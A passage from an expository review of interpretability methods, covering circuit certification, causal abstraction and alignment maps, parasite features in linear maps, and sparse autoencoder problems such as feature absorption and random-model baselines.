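If no single explanation is identifiable, some particular claim about the network still may be. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, ask which claims of this kind a limited number of experiments can establish. Take the claim that some set of at most three units carries a certain piece of information. The first step is to consider the mechanisms for which the claim would be false. If one of them would give exactly the same results in every permitted experiment, no amount of data can settle the matter. If even the hardest one to distinguish would sometimes give different results, enough repetitions will.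 A procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many experiments:

*n* = log(1/α) / *D*\*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and *D*\* is the average information each experiment gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false.

He and colleagues tested this on 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state. Each network had six hidden units and learned to say whether the number of 1s so far was odd, which for two digits is XOR. They let a network read three digits, gave some of its hidden units the activations they would have had after three other digits, and then let it read three more. The intervention succeeded if the final answer was right for the substituted digits followed by the last three. They defined a network's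 circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time.

All 30 networks had 100% accuracy, but the circuit size was 2 in ten of them, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many units carry the answer. The circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold, which the researchers chose. While one network was training, its circuit size fell from 4 to 3 when the best set of three units crossed that threshold.

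The threshold also determines how many interventions are needed to test a claim. With a 5% risk of error, confirming that a set works more than 90% of the time takes at least 293 interventions on average if its true success rate is 94%, but about 5,230 if it is 91%.

The researchers then tested claims about attention heads in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded a claim, such as "at most three heads suffice", and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to confirm it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also passed on new prompts. The other three claims may still be true, since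 failing to certify a claim doesn't refute it.

Measuring success on a batch of prompts is much less reliable. He et al. found that a researcher who tested GPT-2 models on 100 prompts would, 38% of the time, assert a claim that was false by half a percentage point.

Showing that a task needs at most three heads is relatively easy, because one successful set is enough. Showing that no smaller set works requires evidence against every smaller set, and ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. The researchers established the exact circuit size for six of their 16 combinations of model and task. In one family of models that recalled capitals almost perfectly, the version with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger version each needed exactly three.

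Some circuits were unique by this standard. In each of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient for the task with names. This doesn't contradict the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found, because they removed everything outside a circuit and tested what could do the task alone, whereas He and colleagues left the rest of the network running and tested which heads could change its answer.

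### Why "sufficient" doesn't say what a component means

A certificate that two units suffice means that replacing both of their activations with those from another input usually makes the network answer as if it had received that input. A researcher can't tell from the certificate what either unit contributes. If the researcher replaced the activations of P and Q together, the output would follow the substituted input whether P was the NAND gate and Q the NOR gate or the other way round, so the certificate would be correct under both interpretations. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to replace P or Q by itself.

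Even the set as a whole may have more than one possible meaning. In the recurrent networks, a successful set of units could encode the number of 1s or only whether that number is odd, and either would let the network continue correctly. Heads that suffice for recalling capitals could encode the true capital or, like component K, the city that writers usually name. Both descriptions predict the same successes unless the prompts include countries such as Australia, for which the two cities differ.

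The theory would also apply to more specific claims, such as "replacing P's activation on 0, 1 with its activation on 0, 0 reverses the output". Certifying that claim would rule out the interpretation of P as a NAND gate. But to find such a claim, someone has to think of the rival interpretations and work out where their predictions differ.

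## Fitting one algorithm to random language models

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one small network, even though they limited how an analyst could read its units. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already argued that any object runs any program if the mapping between them is loose enough. For example, a program might switch a traffic light from red to green to amber and back to red, while a stone in the morning sun warms from 11 degrees to 12, 13 and 14. A table can pair 11 degrees with red, 12 with green, 13 with amber and 14 with red again. Under that table the stone has run the traffic light program, and under a different table it has run the first four steps of a chess program.

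The table covers only what the stone happened to do. If the traffic light has a pedestrian button, pressing it changes what the light does next, but nothing about the stone corresponds to the button. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it mirrors the program's causal structure. The system needs a separate part for each part of the program's state, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies, even in situations that never arise. Geiger and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks using causal abstraction, a more exact notion from the study of causal models.

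### Translating between a network and an algorithm

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if an analyst can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because both pairs match, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and answers yes if L and R are equal.

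This algorithm is easy to see in some networks. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand in which each object is a number and two units compare the left pair. One unit applies ReLU to the first number minus the second, and the other applies ReLU to the second minus the first. Both units are 0 exactly when the pair matches, so an analyst can read L directly from them.

Another of their circuits, which is harder to classify, has two internal units, here called U and V. U is 1 if the left pair matches and 0 otherwise. V computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies V. Nothing receives U's activation, so an interchange intervention on U never changes the output, whereas changing L always changes the algorithm's answer.

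Researchers score such tests by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the corresponding intervention. If half of all pairs match, U scores only 50%, because an unchanged output is right only when the old and new values of L are the same.

The score improves if the analyst may use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and can translate them back. Here, the map sets L to U and sets R to whether U and V are equal. To intervene, the analyst translates the activations, replaces L with its value from another input, translates back to U and V, and runs the rest of the network. In both rows below, the left pair matches at first, and the new value of L comes from an input whose left pair doesn't match.

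| Right pair | U, V at first | L, R | L, R after replacing L | U, V after translating back | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | No | No |
| Doesn't match | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |

With this map, the IIA is 100%, but the network still doesn't use U. The output changes because mapping back rewrites V. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't really run the algorithm.

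A linear map, in which each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, could not have produced this score. If the activations are (1, 1) and the new L comes from a run with activations (0, 1), V has to fall. If the activations are (1, 0) and the new L comes from a run with activations (0, 0), V has to rise. The difference between the two runs is the same in both cases, and a linear map turns equal differences into equal changes, so it can't make V fall in one case and rise in the other.

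### Why some map always fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if analysts may use any map they like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could in principle list them one after another. This is true of all finite texts.
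2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, suitable activations would lead the network to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Real networks may break some of these conditions. For example, ReLU can destroy information, and some language models may be unable to produce certain words. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second condition, if one ignores rounding. They also cite evidence that language models can in practice produce nearly every word.

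The proof constructs a map that gives every possible set of activations its own number and writes that number into each coordinate. Suppose both pairs match for input X, and only the right pair matches for input Y. The map might turn X's activations into (0.1, 0.1) and Y's into (0.2, 0.2). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the first can stand for L, using a key that lists 0.1 as "matches" and 0.2 as "doesn't match".

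Replacing X's first coordinate with Y's gives (0.2, 0.1), which no input produces by itself. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any unused activations. The algorithm outputs "no" when the left pair doesn't match but the right pair does, so the map translates the combination into activations that make the network output "no". There are always enough unused activations, because the inputs and interventions are countable, while any activations that clearly lead to an answer are surrounded by a continuous region of uncountably many points that lead to the same answer. Repeating the construction layer by layer gives a map that passes every test.

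This codebook is like the stone's table, except that it also has an entry for every possible interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones because it applies to the kind of causal account that philosophers had offered in response to them. Many explanations of the XOR network passed the same tests, but here every algorithm that gives the right answers passes, so passing is not evidence for any of them.

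However, the theorem only shows that a map exists. The map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting. Nobody could write out such a map for a language model, so they ran experiments to find out how flexible a map has to be in practice before it fits things it shouldn't.

### Maps for the equality task

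Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the researchers searched for the units that best matched each variable. The linear map rotates the axes used to describe the activations. The non-linear map is itself a neural network whose calculations can be run backwards. To train the linear and non-linear maps, the researchers kept the original network's weights fixed and adjusted only the map, so that the original network's answers after interventions agreed with the algorithm's as often as possible.

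The first step was to try to fit three algorithms to a three-layer network that did the equality task with over 99% accuracy. The first algorithm calculates L and R separately. The second calculates L, then does everything else in one step. The third copies the first object, then does everything else in one step.

With linear maps, the first two algorithms fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as earlier researchers had also found. With non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference that had seemed to show where the network stores L and R disappeared. The third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small in this case, since the network's activations do seem to identify the first object.

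For two of the three algorithms, ordinary training was enough to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, and even on an equality network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80%. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard the maps were to learn and say that even multi-layered reversible networks failed, but that is true only of the third algorithm.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

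The more striking results come from Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and from many stages of training. The task was again to complete sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other person's name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

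Sutter and colleagues tested models of four sizes. Those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still fitted the algorithm to all four, and they reached an IIA of 100% on versions of all four that had their random starting weights. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models scored lower than the random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the relevant information.

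The theorem doesn't predict the result for random models, because its fifth condition is that the network does the task, and an untrained model gives the wrong name, or no name at all, for most sentences. But an interchange intervention combines activations from two sentences, and a flexible map can translate the combination into activations that happen to produce the right name. The map contains the rule about who gives what to whom. The random model contributes only a record of the sentence, which random weights preserve, and some way of producing each name.

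Luo and colleagues' untrained networks also contained plenty of information, but interpretability researchers rely on interventions to show that a network *uses* its information. But with a flexible map, a perfect score on these interventions doesn't even show that the network can do the task.

As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became enough to fit the algorithm to it. The model began to get names right after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had an IIA of nearly 100% throughout, including before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at around step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words mostly regardless of the sentence. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly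 in step with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition that linear maps measure what the model has learned, while complicated maps partly learn the task themselves, but they can't justify it formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps may partly learn the task too. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can memorise answers that the network doesn't represent, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

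The experiment supports a more modest claim, that simpler and simpler maps were enough to fit the algorithm as the model learned the task. This shows how training changed the model, and it doesn't depend on choosing one map as the right one. But it doesn't identify a point at which the model started to run the algorithm.

### Whether the explanation works on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever any alignment map connects the two, because an analyst with the map can produce every change in the output that the algorithm predicts, and can change one variable without changing the others. But they think some true claims of this kind don't explain much.

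They argue that if a researcher wanted to understand one network only on a fixed list of inputs, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask for. But researchers nearly always observe a network on a sample of inputs and want to know what it will do on others, or after further training. And most tasks, such as summarising a text, don't come with a complete list of inputs.

Suppose a child who has done the equality task with shapes and faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she works out L and R separately and then compares them, she should immediately be able to do the task with a pair of arrows, because she only has to notice whether they match. If she can't, the original explanation was wrong or too general. A codebook for shapes and faces has no entries for arrows, so it makes no prediction about them.

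In a similar test, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The IIA was low, apparently because the map had learned about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. They conclude that generalisation should matter a great deal in this kind of research.

Some evidence suggests that good maps help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues describe work in which researchers used linear maps to find an algorithm's variables inside a language model, then used those variables to predict whether the model would get altered versions of the task right. One task was to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm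 it already used.

Testing maps on new inputs answers the triviality argument better than banning complicated maps, because a complicated map could pass the test and a linear one could fail it. But someone still has to decide which new inputs count. The maps in the Pythia experiments worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have concluded that the maps generalised. Geiger and colleagues don't offer a general rule for restricting maps, because they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

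Analysts face a further choice when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network does the equality task almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better than the simple algorithm does, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. An analyst can say that the network *misrepresents* the pair only by preferring the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the answer as a mistake and correct it. Both are sensible reasons, but IIA measures neither. This is the disjunction problem again, with "match, or this one odd pair" in place of "quarter or slug".

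### When linear maps mislead

Restricting researchers to linear maps rules out the theorem's codebook, but a linear map can still fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an imaginary language model that has one extra unit, whose activation no other part of the model receives. The unit is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. Another activation in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

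Suppose the model writes "is" when that second activation is negative and "are" when it is positive. The activations are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", so the model writes "is" after both. An analyst picks the diagonal direction halfway between the two activations' axes, and shifts "the man" along it until its position on the diagonal matches that of "the woman". This adds 1 to each activation and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". An analyst who saw only this result might think the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, which no competent model of English would do.

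*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as an apparent feature that a map creates by combining a direction that separates inputs with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

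The researchers then looked for such features in real models, using maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number in many layers. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. This result does little harm, because nobody would believe that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

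The other main case is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and researchers have suggested that it records whether the ones digits produce a carry, as they do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If so, replacing the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible maps can, so someone might conclude that the model stores the carry in a form that rotations miss.

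Several checks suggest otherwise. The map selects a two-dimensional plane in the space of activations. Sums with a carry are separated from sums without one along one diagonal of this plane, but only movement along the other diagonal changes the answer by 10. By contrast, when the researchers fitted the same kind of map to ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

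They also removed the whole plane, which lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. A model can sometimes make up for a missing part, as they admit, so this result alone doesn't show that the plane is unused. In the most convincing check, the same kind of map could also link the presence of a carry to changes in the answer other than 10. A real carry only ever adds 10 to the total, so if the method can just as well find a "carry" that adds something else, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this plane for carrying. Llama may still have a carry variable somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

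Makelov and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2024. They described interpretability illusions, which combine a direction that separates inputs but has no effect on the output with a normally dormant direction that does affect it. As *Parasite Features* recounts the exchange, they called the resulting explanations unfaithful for depending on activity that the rest of the network ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention on it could change some ignored activity without being misleading.

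That reply seems right within its limits, and the newer paper uses a different criterion. It objects to linking two directions that are causally unrelated, whether or not the network ignores one of them. But the paper concedes that "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network. It accepts two signs that directions are unrelated. The first is that moving along one direction doesn't change how the other affects the output. The second is that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should process separately. This second sign depends on an optimality assumption. The assumption is safe for English verbs, because a strange rule about gender would soon show up in the model's sentences, but it would be much riskier for tasks that people understand less well.

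### Restricting the map: fact or choice

Once researchers have chosen a class of maps and a set of inputs, whether some map in that class fits an algorithm is a fact about the network. For example, there either is or isn't a rotation that makes Llama drop the carry. Cummins's account of function leads one to expect relative facts like this, and the answer may differ for another class of maps.

The choice of class also expresses a hypothesis about how the network stores information. Units compute weighted sums, so the next layer can immediately use any information that a weighted sum can extract, but not information that has to be looked up in a codebook by serial number. This is a good reason to try linear maps first, but the hypothesis that the information is stored linearly can be false. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in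 the direction of a pattern of activations and the symbol's position in the pattern's size. When they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model with a comparable non-linear variable, though *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when researchers have reason to think the features they are looking for are linear.

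The best evidence comes from tests whose results don't depend on the map. Deleting U from the two-unit circuit leaves every answer correct. V alone holds only the final answer, which isn't enough to determine whether the left pair matches. So the circuit doesn't need a separate record of L at that point, and no alignment map can change that. A realist can reasonably say that the circuit doesn't run the algorithm, even though it scores 100%.

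For someone who judges explanations only by their usefulness, the answer depends on the use. A researcher can use the map for the carry as it is to make Llama answer 81 instead of 91. But a researcher who relied on the map would also expect Llama to get sums with a carry wrong after those two dimensions are damaged, and it hardly does.

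## Features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models

Testing an alignment map requires a proposed algorithm, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has one. Researchers therefore want a method that lists a model's features even when they don't know in advance what to look for. The most popular such method since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions.

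Researchers first hoped that single units and attention heads would be the right parts of a network to list, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. But many units, including some in InceptionV1, respond to several unrelated things. This may be because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

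### Rewriting an activation as a sum

An encoder turns an activation *x*, which is a list of numbers, into a much longer list *z*. A decoder then turns *z* into *x̂*, an approximation of the original:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *e*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

*E* and *D* are grids of weights, and *e* and *d* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is a direction, so apart from the constants, *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its entry in *z*. Researchers call an entry of *z*, together with its direction, a latent. The term distinguishes these parts of the autoencoder from features of the model, which they may or may not match. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

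Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in *z*)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours using few latents at a time, and the engineer chooses its strength, λ. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *z*. In a typical case, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues represented activations of 2,304 numbers with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at once (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

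Suppose a model uses two numbers to store what a text says about an object. The first is 3 if the object is blue, the second is 4 if it is square, and otherwise they are 0. An autoencoder with three latents has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. It can reconstruct a blue square exactly in two ways:

(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

| Object | Activation | Penalty using only "blue" and "square" | Penalty with a "blue square" latent |
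|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (3, 0) | 3λ | 3λ |
| Red square | (0, 4) | 4λ | 4λ |
| Blue square | (3, 4) | 7λ | 5λ |

The third latent lowers the loss, and an encoder can easily produce this result. A "blue" latent with activation ReLU(first number − 0.75 × second number) outputs 3 for a blue circle and 0 for a blue square. Training therefore favours a "blue" latent that is inactive for some blue things and a separate latent for blue squares, even though the model in this example stores colour and shape separately.

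Using this penalty means assuming that the model encodes information as a sum of a few directions, and that the sum with the lowest penalty is the one the model uses. This is plausible for language, where most concepts come up rarely, but less so for chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together unless it makes assumptions beyond reconstruction. Fodor made much the same objection about whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small dark moving things, since the two occur together in the frog's habitat.

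### Evidence that the features are in the model

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and found latents that were active on DNA sequences and on legal language. Many of the latents recurred in a second model trained from a different random start. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they raised the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model claimed to be the bridge. This intervention, called steering, is better evidence of a latent's function than a list of examples that activate it, because steering changes what the model writes. But a latent raised to an unnaturally high value may have effects that it doesn't normally have.

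Later researchers tested the method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, made activations by adding four directions that switched on and off independently. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. If the activations fit its assumptions, the method can therefore find real features even in heavy superposition.

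Researchers can also edit facts through latents. In a test called RAVEL, they replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, ordinary autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored about 0.72 to 0.74.

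### Dictionaries of different sizes

If features exist independently of the dictionary used to extract them, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one and add what the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved.

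In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding others to the smaller dictionary made reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the similar latents already there. Some of these resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were sums of a few simpler ones. It represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, they gave a language model the labels of the simpler latents and asked which of five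 original latents they made up. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These breakdowns accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" direction may contain something that its parts leave out. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty, and therefore the same bias as the first. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show that the model builds the "Einstein" direction from these parts.

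The experiment is still a strong objection to the idea that one dictionary is unique, complete and indivisible, which is what Leask and colleagues mean by "canonical". But a model could represent blue, square and blue square, so the result is not evidence against the existence of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the best one for the task, as Williams and colleagues' pluralism would suggest. A realist can reply that the sparsity penalty produced the composite latents, so a better training objective might find a canonical dictionary. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists.

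### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an autoencoder's random starting weights affect what it learns. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

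Only 42% of the latents were shared. With 131,000 latents and a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

One unmatched latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, so the unmatched latents weren't all noise. Its partner in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of only 0.10, was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more of the autoencoders were easier to label.

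Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs than smaller ones. They should have overlapped more if the only reason for the differences were that the model has far more features than either dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier researchers had reported that over 90% of latents were shared in GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the penalty than with TopK. But more overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are closer to the real features, because in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the design that recovered the real directions was TopK.

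Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Their results make it hard to defend the latents from any single run as the definitive list of features. But a latent that appears in runs from nine different starting points is a better candidate for a real feature than one that appears in only one run, and a realist could reasonably start with the latents that recur.

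### A latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues found a different problem while studying how Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. Latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". The model could still identify the first letter of "short", and a simple probe could read the letter from the activations.

Another latent, number 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but on this word it was about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it contributed about as much of that component. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction before ablating it, the ablation made no significant difference. Chanin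 and colleagues say the "short" latent had absorbed the more general feature.

The sparsity penalty causes this in the same way it produced the "blue square" latent. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "short" and for starting with S would have to activate both on that word. A single latent that combines them incurs a smaller penalty. In the experiment with four artificial directions, the researchers changed the data so that the second direction could be active only when the first was. The first latent then stopped responding whenever the second direction was active, and the second latent combined both directions. The other two latents remained perfect.

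Absorption occurred in every language model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, warns that the exceptions are unpredictable. A latent might respond to 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Having too few latents causes a related problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates this with a single latent and two artificial features, one of which occurs only with the other. The latent mixed the two, and a stronger penalty did not separate them.

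Researchers are still working on remedies for absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a formula for the critical strength of the penalty when one feature implies another. *C²R*, a 2026 conference paper by Jin, Wang and colleagues, still describes absorption as widespread and proposes training autoencoders to treat related inputs more consistently.

Absorption is a fault in the method, and the argument for this presupposes that the feature exists. Chanin and colleagues could say that latent 6510 should have been active on "short" only because a probe and ablations had shown that the model uses the first letter there. Gemma got the letter right, so it did not misrepresent the word even though the latent was inactive. But anyone relying on the latent as a detector would wrongly conclude that the feature was absent, which could matter a great deal if the label were "deception" instead of "starts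 with S".

### How latents get their labels

Researchers use language models to label latents because there can be tens of thousands of them, too many to label by hand. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5. In another version, called fuzzing, the scoring model receives passages with certain words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent.

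A label can score very well and still be wrong in an important way. Suppose 8% of the words in a text start with S, and a latent responds to 95% of them and nothing else. To score the label "starts with S", a researcher shows the scorer 50 single words that activate the latent and 50 random words that don't. All the words in the first group start with S. Only about 0.4% of the words that don't activate the latent start with S, so four times out of five the second group will contain no such words and the label will get a perfect score. To find the exceptions, a researcher would have to deliberately test words that start with S, such as "short".

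More fundamentally, the score measures only how well a description matches a latent's activity, not what the language model does with the information. In the toy fire alarm, a label for the idle unit C would score as well as a label for A.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, though in some versions they kept the original list of numbers that represents each word. They then trained autoencoders on each version and scored the labels of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

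In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions did relatively worse. A control that gave a word different random numbers each time it appeared scored close to chance.

Language models with random weights also passed interchange interventions when the alignment map was flexible enough, because the map itself supplied the rule the models lacked. When sparse autoencoders find features in random models, the structure probably comes from the text. A latent for "short" only requires that word to produce similar activations each time, which can happen with random weights. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make activations look sparser than their inputs.

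Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, most latents continued to respond to only one word or a few. They also mention an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their result therefore shows that a high average label score is poor evidence that training produced the features, but not that the features in trained models are illusory.

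*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this result in a more general argument. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper produces a similar illusion with a random language model and 300 film reviews, in which parts of the activations correlate "significantly" with whether a review is positive.

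The usual statistical correction would remove most of those correlations, but it wouldn't help with Heap and colleagues' labels, which do predict when the latents are active. Researchers can detect that problem only by comparing the trained network with random ones. The comparison can take little compute, because 20 random versions are enough for a test at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one block of layers at a time, or using partly trained models, to find out where a result comes from.

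The paper attributes the problems with sparse autoencoders mainly to the fact that many dictionaries fit the same activations, and recommends restricting which dictionaries are allowed. That would help narrow the choice to a single dictionary, but the sparsity penalty is already such a restriction, and absorption shows that a restriction can select the wrong dictionary.

### Autoencoders that start random and stay random

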